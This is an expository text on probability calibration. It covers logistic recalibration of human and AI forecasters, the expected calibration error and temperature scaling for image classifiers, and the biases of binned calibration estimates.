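In the spring, Metaculus compared the bot and Pro teams on 99 questions and put the 95% interval for the bots' score at −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was also well within what chance could produce, although Pros still took the top four places in the individual ranking. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. By November, Alexander (2026) considered the matter settled for traditional questions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and listed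 harder kinds that remained open, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

All these comparisons concern accuracy, and equally accurate forecasters may not be equally well calibrated. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many events an 85% chance, and 85% of them happen. His Brier score is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. A second forecaster is better at picking events that will happen but is underconfident. She gives each of her events a 70% chance, and 91% of them happen, so her score is 0.91 × 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.49 = 0.126. The two would be nearly tied on a leaderboard, although he is calibrated and her forecasts are 21 points too low. Replacing her 70% with 91% would improve her score to 0.082, while replacing his 85% with any other number would worsen his.

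### Logistic recalibration

The usual way of making this correction is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling after the computer scientist John Platt. It works on the log-odds of a forecast. The odds are q/(1 − q), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

L = ln( q / (1 − q) ).

A forecast of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, higher forecasts have positive log-odds, and 0.3 and 0.7 are mirror images at −0.85 and 0.85. The method multiplies L by a number a, adds a number b, and turns the result back into a probability:

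L′ = aL + b, and q′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−L′)).

A forecast of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 and log-odds of 0.847. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, the new log-odds are 1.5 × 0.847 = 1.271. The new odds are e^1.271 = 3.56, so the new forecast is 3.56/4.56, or about 0.78. The same a and b change 0.30 to 0.22 and 0.90 to 0.96, and leave 0.50 unchanged.

Setting a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, which suits an underconfident forecaster, while setting it between 0 and 1 pulls them toward 50%, which suits an overconfident one. The shift b moves all forecasts in the same direction, which helps when a forecaster overstates the chance of everything. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, 0.70 becomes 0.59 and 0.50 becomes 0.38.

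To find a and b, one takes questions that have already resolved and chooses the pair that makes

Σ [ y ln q′ + (1 − y) ln(1 − q′) ]

as large as possible. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the new forecast gave to what actually happened. If the forecaster was already calibrated, the fit should come out near a = 1 and b = 0, with some error when few questions have resolved. Temperature scaling, which is common for image classifiers, is a close relative with a single fitted number.

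As long as a is positive, the method only changes the probability assigned to each group of forecasts, so any improvement in the Brier score comes from a better calibration score. The method therefore cannot correct errors that cancel across subjects. For the forecaster who said 70% about both elections and wars, the events happened 70% of the time overall, so a fit to the pooled forecasts gives no reason to change the 70%, even though the forecasts should be 90% for one subject and 50% for the other.

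### What recalibration gained for AI forecasters

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently. They found that language models hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 0.6 to an event whose probability is 0.85, and suspect that training on people's ratings of the models' answers causes this. Rewording the models' instructions did little to help.

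On 498 ForecastBench questions, recalibration reduced the Brier score of the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It multiplied the average's log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, a value that Alur and colleagues took from earlier theoretical work. The superforecasters scored 0.1110, so the correction moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead, though neither gap was large enough to rule out chance. The improvement also implies that the original calibration score was at least 0.0064, which corresponds to a typical gap of 8 percentage points between forecast and frequency.

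The correction worked better when Alur and colleagues fitted it to other questions from the same benchmark than when they fitted it to an older set of questions. The scores were 0.1071 and 0.1104, and the second was worse than the score with the fixed value.

For a fair comparison, the researchers also applied the correction to the superforecasters' forecasts. The best multiplier was 1.72, almost the same as the AI system's, and the system stayed ahead. Individual superforecasters' forecasts were not necessarily too close to 50%, because the human figure for each question was the median of about eight people, and combining calibrated forecasts can produce one that is too close to 50%. Suppose that an event starts at even odds and two people with independent evidence each arrive at 70%. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so their combined evidence gives odds of 49/9, or 84%,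 while the average of their forecasts is still 70%. The Good Judgment Project pushed its combined forecasts towards the extremes for this reason.

The bots in Metaculus's tournaments gained more. Logistic recalibration of their forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved the Brier score by about 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. A gain of 0.016 requires a typical gap of nearly 13 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies.

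Cassi, by contrast, did not recalibrate its forecasts because it found current models already broadly well calibrated, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in early 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Newer models may be one reason, though Cassi was then using OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Its procedure may matter as much. Another model reviews the reasoning before the final forecast, and on market questions a model may revise a forecast far from the market price. The company gave no figures for its finding, so it is weaker evidence than the measured gains, but its system went on to lead ForecastBench that summer.

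The correction would make a forecaster who no longer needs it less accurate. Multiplying log-odds by √3 turns 0.70 into 0.81. If events given 70% happen 70% of the time, this raises the Brier score on those questions by 0.113², or about 0.013, which is twice what the AIA Forecaster gained overall. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters are now sometimes too confident in their reasoning, and in those cases the multiplier should be below 1. Anyone who recalibrates a forecaster therefore has to refit a and b whenever the model or the mix of questions changes, after waiting for enough new questions to resolve.

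## Image classifiers and the expected calibration error

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers can test one on thousands of already labelled pictures in minutes, whereas tournament forecasters wait weeks or months to learn whether they were right. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. For each picture, the network gives every class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence. The confidence is the forecast q, and the event is that the answer is right.

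Outcomes are therefore plentiful, but the forecasts hardly ever repeat. The Weather Channel used eleven values, so Bickel and Kim could count the wet days for each. A network's confidence may be 0.8137 for one picture and 0.8142 for the next, and never take either value again. The observed frequency for 0.8137 then comes from one picture and can only be 0 or 1, so any confidence in between would look miscalibrated, as it would for a rain forecast judged on a single day.

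### The ECE and its binned estimate

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the actual frequency and the forecast:

ECE = E |c(q) − q|

The average runs over all the pictures that the network might receive, including those that nobody has tested. The ECE is thus a property of the network and its source of pictures, and a finite test can only estimate it. The usual estimate, the binned ECE, pools pictures with similar confidence. One sorts the n test pictures into M bins by confidence. If bin m holds n_m pictures, acc_m is the share of them with a right answer, and conf_m is their average confidence, then

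binned ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|.

Here is the calculation for 100 pictures in three bins:

| Average confidence | Pictures | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share of pictures × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The binned ECE is 0.08. The average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.75, so the network is overconfident by 0.06 overall. The binned ECE is larger because the network is underconfident in the last bin. Averaging the squares of the gaps gives 0.0073, which is the calibration score from the Brier score. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.11.

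The formula uses the average confidence in each bin because using the midpoint can hide miscalibration. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four forecasts of 0, after which the event happened once, and four forecasts of 1, after which it happened three times. With two bins of equal width, the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75, which match the observed frequencies exactly, although each forecast value differs from the observed frequency by 0.25.

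Researchers choose the number and placement of the bins. Some use bins of equal width, and others use bins with equal numbers of pictures. The binned ECE can be too low, because opposite errors cancel inside a bin, or too high, because chance creates gaps in bins with few pictures. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) points out that even without bins, the ECE is not continuous, so a tiny change in the forecasts can change it a lot.

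Binning is much older than the term ECE. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a 1920 table in which the meteorologist Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) credits the definition of the ECE to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the names ECE and MCE in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), for estimates that used ten bins and applied to yes-or-no outcomes. In one of their simulations, a classifier got 99% of 1,000 test cases right but had an ECE of 0.14. Recalibrating its outputs lowered the ECE to 0.00, rounded to two decimals, and left the accuracy at 99%.

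### Overconfident networks in 2017

The measure became popular in machine learning after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied it to the networks of the time. An earlier study, from 2005, had found that neural networks were well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width and tested networks on several collections of pictures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of their results:

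| Pictures | Network | Wrong answers | Binned ECE | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Bird species | ResNet, 50 layers | 22.5% | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 2.0% | 0.44% | 0.17% |

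On CIFAR-100, ResNet made far fewer mistakes than LeNet, a 1998 design, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The low calibration error for house numbers is weak evidence of good forecasts, because a network that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most 2 percentage points overall.

Guo and colleagues also reported the MCE, but warned that it depends heavily on the bins and is poorly suited to small test sets. After one recalibration method, the 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.54% on CIFAR-10 and an MCE of 72.64%. The bin with that gap could have held at most 0.54/72.64, or 0.7%, of the 10,000 test pictures, which is about 74 pictures.

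To look for causes, they changed the networks' design and training. The ECE on CIFAR-100 grew as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. It also grew when they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large internal numbers that discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated.

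They proposed a mechanism that could connect these findings. Networks learn by reducing the log loss, which for one picture is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards calibrated forecasts, but training applies it only to the training pictures, and a large network eventually gets almost all of those right. From then on, it can reduce the loss only by becoming more confident. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 on a picture reduces its loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A confidence near 1 is calibrated on the training pictures, but it is far too high on new pictures, where a quarter of the answers are wrong. Late in the training of one 110-layer network, the log loss on test pictures rose while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%.

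Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites a later proof by Bai and colleagues that some very simple classifiers are overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters. Memorizing the training images can therefore be only part of the explanation for overconfidence.

### Temperature scaling

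Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before they become probabilities. If z_k is the logit for class k, the probability of that class is

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T),

where the sum runs over all classes. With T = 1, the probabilities are the network's own. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1. The table shows what happens at other temperatures:

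| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Very high | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Dividing three numbers by the same positive number does not change which is largest, so "cat" remains the answer at any finite temperature. The method can therefore change a network's confidence but never its accuracy. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, which helps when a network is overconfident, and a temperature below 1 raises it. With two classes, temperature scaling is logistic recalibration with a = 1/T and b = 0.

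With more than two classes, the new confidence depends on both the old confidence and how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose one picture has probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another has 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Both have a confidence of 0.50, but at T = 2 the first falls to 0.47 and the second to 0.41, because the second picture's remaining probability is spread more evenly.

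T is the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled pictures the network did not train on. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 such pictures for CIFAR-100 and 25,000 for ImageNet. More flexible methods usually did no better. Matrix scaling replaces T with 10,100 numbers when there are 100 classes. Fitted to only 5,000 pictures, it raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49%. Histogram binning recalibrates each class separately, so it can change which class has the highest probability. On ImageNet, it raised the 152-layer ResNet's error rate from 22.3% to 48.1%.

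The low calibration errors reported after temperature scaling may be underestimates. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that methods of this kind were less calibrated than reported, since using more bins gave a higher measured error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### A network that always has the same confidence

A much cruder change would have given an even lower ECE. The 152-layer ResNet was right on 77.7% of the ImageNet test pictures. Suppose we keep its answers but replace every confidence with the network's accuracy on an earlier set of 25,000 pictures. All the test pictures then fall into one bin, and the binned ECE is the difference between the network's accuracies on the two sets. For sets of this size, that difference would average about 0.3 percentage points by chance, compared with an ECE of 1.86% after temperature scaling.

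The constant confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example with 100 pictures, someone who checked the 20 answers with the lowest confidence would find 8 mistakes. If every confidence were 0.75, they would have to choose 20 at random and would find 5 on average. Yet the binned ECE would improve from 0.08 to 0. The Brier score would get slightly worse, from 0.186 to 0.188 (if every picture has the average confidence of its bin). Like a rain forecast that always gives the base rate, the constant is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cases, so an ECE is hard to interpret without the accuracy and a proper scoring rule.

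### Newer networks

Guo and colleagues' 2017 results suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they became larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 networks from 16 families and found no such general trend. Two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested. Unlike ResNets, these designs do not use convolutions, which pass small filters over the picture.

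Within most families, the larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE, but neither size nor the amount of training data explained the differences between families. The researchers trained versions of one ResNet on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures before adapting them to ImageNet, and after temperature scaling the versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They concluded that a network's design matters a great deal to its calibration.

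They also asked whether a user should prefer the more accurate network or the better calibrated one. In their example, one network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, while the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The user could refuse low-confidence answers for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network gave a lower total penalty unless the user refused more than 70% of the answers.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, whereas the leading networks of 2017 had been overconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the pictures and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. ConvNeXt is convolutional, so the difference between convolutional and other networks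 does not explain the result. The newer networks were trained extensively with strong measures against overfitting, which would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that weak weight decay goes with overconfidence. But comparing finished networks cannot separate the effect of training from that of design.

Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on blurred, pixelated and otherwise corrupted pictures. Corruption reduces accuracy more than it reduces confidence. The older networks, which tended to be overconfident already, became more so. The newer ones became better calibrated because their accuracy fell closer to their low confidence. Temperature scaling removed this advantage. For EVA, fitting the temperature on clean pictures raised the network's confidence, which increased the ECE on the most heavily corrupted pictures by 0.034 compared with no scaling.

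*TrustMix* (2026) proposes a recalibration method meant to hold up better on such pictures. The paper fits several methods, including its own, on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then tests them on pictures with the worst level of corruption. TrustMix had the lowest ECE or was statistically tied for it in every case, but some other methods had a better log loss on some combinations of network and pictures.

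Results differed again on four sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound, where Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new. An ECE measured on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence of how well calibrated a network will be in a clinic.

Overconfidence also persists in vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such models expressed nearly 100% confidence in objects that were not in the picture.

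All of these measurements need a correct label for each picture, but people disagree about some pictures. Suppose six out of ten people call a blurry animal a cat, four call it a dog, and the dataset records only the majority label, "cat". If a network answers "cat" with confidence 0.6 on 100 such pictures, it matches the recorded label every time. It would look underconfident, with a binned ECE of 0.4 on these pictures, and temperature scaling would raise its confidence, even though 0.6 is exactly the share of people who say "cat". *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) therefore recalibrates networks to the full distribution of people's labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also uses datasets that record this distribution to test calibration.

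### Which probabilities are calibrated

The usual ECE uses only the probability of the network's answer, but a user may also need the probabilities of the other classes. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, imagine a self-driving car whose classifier gives a 90% probability that the road is empty. It matters whether the remaining 10% is for a person or for an animal.

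With more than two classes, calibration can mean at least three things. Top-answer calibration means that a share q of all answers with confidence q are right. Class-wise calibration means that, for each class, a share q of all pictures given probability q for that class belong to it. Whole-vector calibration means that, among all pictures given the same list of probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions.

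An example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues shows how far apart these can be. Here it is with 60 pictures and the classes from the car, ten pictures for each forecast:

| Forecast: empty, person, animal | Empty | Person | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
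| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The confidence is always 0.6, and the answers are right for 6 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 7 + 5 = 36 of the 60 pictures, which is 60%. Top-answer calibration therefore holds, so the ECE is zero. Class-wise calibration holds too. For example, "person" has probability 0.3 in the first and last rows, and 6 of those 20 pictures show a person. But no row's forecast matches the actual proportions in its pictures. In the last row, the forecast gives "person" a 30% chance, but 40% of the pictures show a person.

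A network can have top-answer calibration without being calibrated for each answer separately. Suppose it answers "cat" 50 times and "dog" 50 times, always with a confidence of 0.8, and all the "cat" answers and 30 of the "dog" answers are right. It is calibrated over the 100 answers, but its confidence is 20 points too low for cats and 20 points too high for dogs, as with the forecaster who said 70% about both elections and wars. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) argues that users will expect calibration for each answer, because they always see the answer together with its confidence.

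Class-wise calibration does not guarantee top-answer calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a case with 40 pictures in which every class is calibrated, but 7 of the 20 top answers with a confidence of 0.4 are right, while top-answer calibration requires 8.

Whole-vector calibration implies both of the others, but testing it takes far more data. If we round each probability to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible forecasts for three classes and 92,378 for ten, while the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to tell a classifier with whole-vector calibration from one that is far from it grows exponentially with the number of classes. Studies of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, therefore usually report the ECE of the top answer.

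## Measuring calibration when the right answer is known

We don't know the actual frequency c(q) for a real classifier, so we can't tell how far its binned ECE is from its true ECE. In a simulation, we choose the distribution of the forecasts and the value of c(q) for each forecast q, which fixes the true ECE. A computer then draws an outcome for every forecast, so that the event happens with probability c(q), and calculates the binned ECE from the forecasts and outcomes alone. Repeating this thousands of times gives the average estimate, and subtracting the true ECE gives the estimation bias. The bias can be positive or negative, and in the simplest cases we can work it out by hand.

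### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so her true ECE is 0, and that n of her forecasts fall into one bin, all of them close to q. As with the rain forecasts, chance gives the observed frequency a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n) around q. On a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The average gap in the bin is therefore about

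0.8 × √( q(1 − q)/n ).

Because the ECE adds up absolute gaps, these do not cancel between bins, and the average estimate is above zero.

Suppose a perfect forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of √(q(1 − q)) is then π/8, or 0.393. With 10 bins of 100 forecasts, the average binned ECE is 0.8 × 0.393/√100 = 0.031. With 100 bins of 10 forecasts, it is 0.8 × 0.393/√10 = 0.099. The bell curve is a rough approximation for only ten cases, but the exact binomial probabilities give 0.100. The forecaster would therefore seem to be off by about 3 percentage points with 10 bins and about 10 with 100 bins.

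Chance adds much less to a gap that is already large. Here are the averages for a bin of 100 forecasts near 0.5, where the standard deviation is 0.05:

| True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 |

Chance can only raise the measured gap when the true gap is 0, whereas at a true gap of 0.10 it raises and lowers the measured gap about equally often, and the effects nearly cancel. The upward bias is therefore largest for the best-calibrated forecasters, and it makes true gaps of 0 and 0.02 hard to tell apart.

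### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Binning can also make the estimated ECE too low, and this bias does not come from chance. Suppose that half the forecasts in a bin are 0.61 and half are 0.69, and that the event happens in 69% of the first group and 61% of the second. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.65, so the binned ECE is 0. But each forecast is 0.08 away from the actual frequency in its group, so the true ECE is 0.08. More data would not help, because the errors would still cancel within the bin.

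*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example. A classifier has a confidence of 0.52 on 450 answers, all wrong, and 0.58 on 550 answers, all right. If the two values share a bin, its average confidence is 0.553 and its accuracy is 0.550, so the binned ECE is 0.003. If each value has its own bin, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.52 and 0.42, and the ECE is 0.465.

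Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured calibration error. They also proved that for any choice of bins there is a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error, measured as the square root of the squared ECE, is at least 0.49. In their ImageNet experiment, with 25,000 test pictures, the measured error after recalibration was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer ones. But finer bins also increase the gaps due to chance, so a higher estimate alone does not prove that errors had been cancelling.

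Errors cancel in the expected calibration error (ECE) only when some forecasts in a bin are too high and others are too low. A network that is overconfident at every level of confidence has no such bins, so even a few wide bins give the correct ECE if there is enough data.

### How many bins, and where to put them

A larger number of bins reduces the cancelling and increases the gaps due to chance. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put a limit on both. They assume that c(q) changes smoothly, so that moving q by some amount moves c(q) by at most L times as much. With B bins of equal width and n forecasts, the average distance between the binned ECE and the true ECE is then at most

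(1 + L)/B + √( 2B ln 2 / n ).

The first term comes from putting different forecasts into one bin and falls as B grows. The second comes from chance and rises with B. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best B that is proportional to the cube root of n. For L = 1, the results are:

| Forecasts | Best number of bins | Limit on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 0.12 |
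| 1,000,000 | 226 | 0.027 |

With a thousand times as much data, one can use ten times as many bins, and the limit falls to a tenth. This limit is for the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 1,000 evenly spread forecasts and 23 bins would have an average binned ECE of about 0.05. The formula is so more useful for showing how the number of bins should grow than for judging a particular result. Futami and Fujisawa also point out that the two biases have opposite signs, so the binned ECE can on average be above or below the true ECE.

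Neural networks are often very confident, so equal-width bins put most answers into the top one or two bins, where errors can cancel, and leave the others nearly empty. Equal-count bins are narrow where forecasts are crowded but very wide where forecasts are rare, a drawback that Nixon and colleagues acknowledge.

The choice of bins can change which method looks best. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight ways of recalibrating a CIFAR-10 network. Temperature scaling came first under the usual ECE with equal-width bins, but fifth when they switched only the bins to equal-count ones. They also compared the rankings from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.59 for equal-count measures and 0.37 for equal-width ones, so equal-count bins made the ranking less dependent on the number of bins, though still far from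 independent of it.

### Subtracting the part due to chance

For the squared ECE, we can calculate the upward bias and remove it. If a group of n cases has the forecast q and the observed frequency f, the squared gap is on average

(c(q) − q)² + c(q)(1 − c(q))/n.

The second term is the variance of f, and f(1 − f)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of it. Subtracting this estimate from (f − q)² gives an unbiased estimate of (c(q) − q)².

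The forecaster with the invented record of 100 days had a calibration score of 0.0075, which is the uncorrected squared ECE. The correction changes it as follows:

| Forecast | Days | Observed frequency | Squared gap | Correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0023 | −0.0023 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 0.0083 | 0.0017 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0130 | −0.0105 |
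| 0.9 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.0400 | 0.0233 | 0.0167 |

The average difference, weighted by the number of days, is −0.0008. A squared error cannot be negative, but an estimate of it that is right on average must sometimes be negative when the true value is close to zero. The 100 days therefore provide no evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated, although three of his four points are off the diagonal.

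Meteorologists introduced this correction in 2012, and Kumar, Liang and Ma worked out how much data it saves. For a forecaster who uses B different values, the sample needed is proportional to B without the correction and to √B with it. Going from 10 values to 100 therefore takes about ten times as much data without the correction, but only about three times as much with it. The correction helps because the uncorrected errors for each value all go in the same direction and add up, while the corrected errors go both ways and largely cancel.

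The correction does not account for errors that cancel inside a bin. It also does not apply exactly to the ordinary ECE, because the average of an absolute value has no such simple formula. Kumar, Liang and Ma proposed an approximate correction for the ordinary ECE, which worked well in experiments but has no guarantee.

### Simulated networks with a known error

The size of the two biases in practice depends on how real forecasts are distributed and how miscalibrated they are. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) took the outputs of ten image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and fitted two smooth curves to each, one for the distribution of confidences and one for c(q). They treated the fitted curves as the truth, which gave them an exact calibration error (measured as the square root of the squared ECE). From each pair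 of curves they drew 1,000 artificial test sets of various sizes and compared the estimates from these sets with the exact value.

The binned estimate could be too high or too low. The number of bins that gave the smallest bias grew with the sample size. Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimate tested. The bias also grew as the true error shrank, as the table for a single bin suggests it would.

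The best number of bins depends on the curves, which are unknown in practice, so they proposed choosing the number from the data. Their sweep method starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time. It stops when the observed frequency in some bin is lower than in the bin before it, and uses the last number of bins for which this didn't happen. They reasoned that a sensible classifier's accuracy should rise with its confidence, so a dip probably means that the bins have become too small. Across all the networks and sample sizes, the sweep method's average bias was about a third smaller than that of the corrected estimate with 15 equal-count bins. The corrected estimate did better when the simulated networks were perfectly calibrated.

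This comparison somewhat favours the sweep method because all the fitted curves for c(q) rise steadily, as the method assumes. It also provides little evidence about cancelling like that in the 0.61 and 0.69 example, where the frequency falls as the forecast rises.

The choice of estimate affected which recalibration method was selected. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used an estimate to choose among histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. They chose the best method, judged by the fitted curves, for three networks when they used the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and for seven when they used the sweep method.

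They also asked how small an error a test can detect if it wrongly finds a perfectly calibrated forecaster miscalibrated only 5% of the time. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10 points. Most tournaments have far fewer than 10,000 resolved questions, so a forecaster's record there can rule out only large errors.

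### Why no estimate works without assumptions

Better bins and corrections reduce the biases, but no method can remove them in every case. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) prove this in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* with a short argument that compares two worlds.

In the first world, the forecasts are spread over a narrow range around 0.5, and no value repeats. When the forecast is q, the event happens with probability q, so the forecaster is calibrated and the squared ECE is 0.

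In the second world, every new case is a random draw from a list of a trillion cases from the first world, each with its forecast and outcome. Each forecast value appears on the list only once, so its outcome is fixed in advance, and c(q) is either 0 or 1. The gap between c(q) and q is about 0.5 everywhere, and the squared ECE is about 0.25.

In a sample of 1,000 cases from either world, only a repeated entry from the list can help distinguish the two worlds, and the probability of a repeat is about one in two million. Without a repeat, the records from the two worlds have the same distribution, so any estimation method gives practically the same average result in both. If that average is t, it is off by t in the first world and by 0.25 − t in the second, so the larger error is at least 0.125. Collecting more cases does not help, since the list can always be made longer. For forecasts near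 some other value q, the same argument gives an error of at least q(1 − q)/2.

The argument adapts an earlier theorem from *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). The theorem covers methods that state an upper limit for the ECE and are right with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whatever distribution the data come from. If no forecast value repeats, such a limit must also be at least as high as the average of |y − q| with the same probability. For forecasts near 0.5, this average is about 0.5, so the limit stays at about 0.5 or higher however many cases there are, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

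Despite the theorem, we can still show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. If events forecast at about 0.7 happen 40% of the time, some of the forecasts must be wrong, whatever happens at each exact value. But we cannot confirm that a forecaster is calibrated, because errors at neighbouring values may cancel out.

The difficulty also disappears when the forecaster uses only a few values. The Weather Channel used each of its eleven values repeatedly, so the observed frequencies approach the actual ones as the record grows. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved the corresponding result for recalibration. Histogram binning can guarantee calibration without assumptions because it replaces all the forecasts in a bin with one number, whereas logistic recalibration and temperature scaling cannot because their outputs vary continuously.

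Histogram binning needs more data, however, because it estimates a separate frequency for each bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma combined the two approaches by fitting a smooth curve, as logistic recalibration does, then sorting the fitted values into bins and replacing each value with its bin's average. The fitted values in a bin vary much less than the outcomes, which are all 0 or 1, so their average is more precise. On CIFAR-10, with 100 bins per class and 1,000 pictures for recalibration, the combined method's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's. The method still outputs a finite number of values, so its calibration error can be measured.

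### Assumptions that make estimation possible

The second world is implausible because it would require events forecast at 0.50001 always to happen and those forecast at 0.50002 never to happen, with further reversals all along the scale. We can estimate calibration if we assume that the calibration curve does not behave this way, and that assumption should rule out as few other curves as possible.

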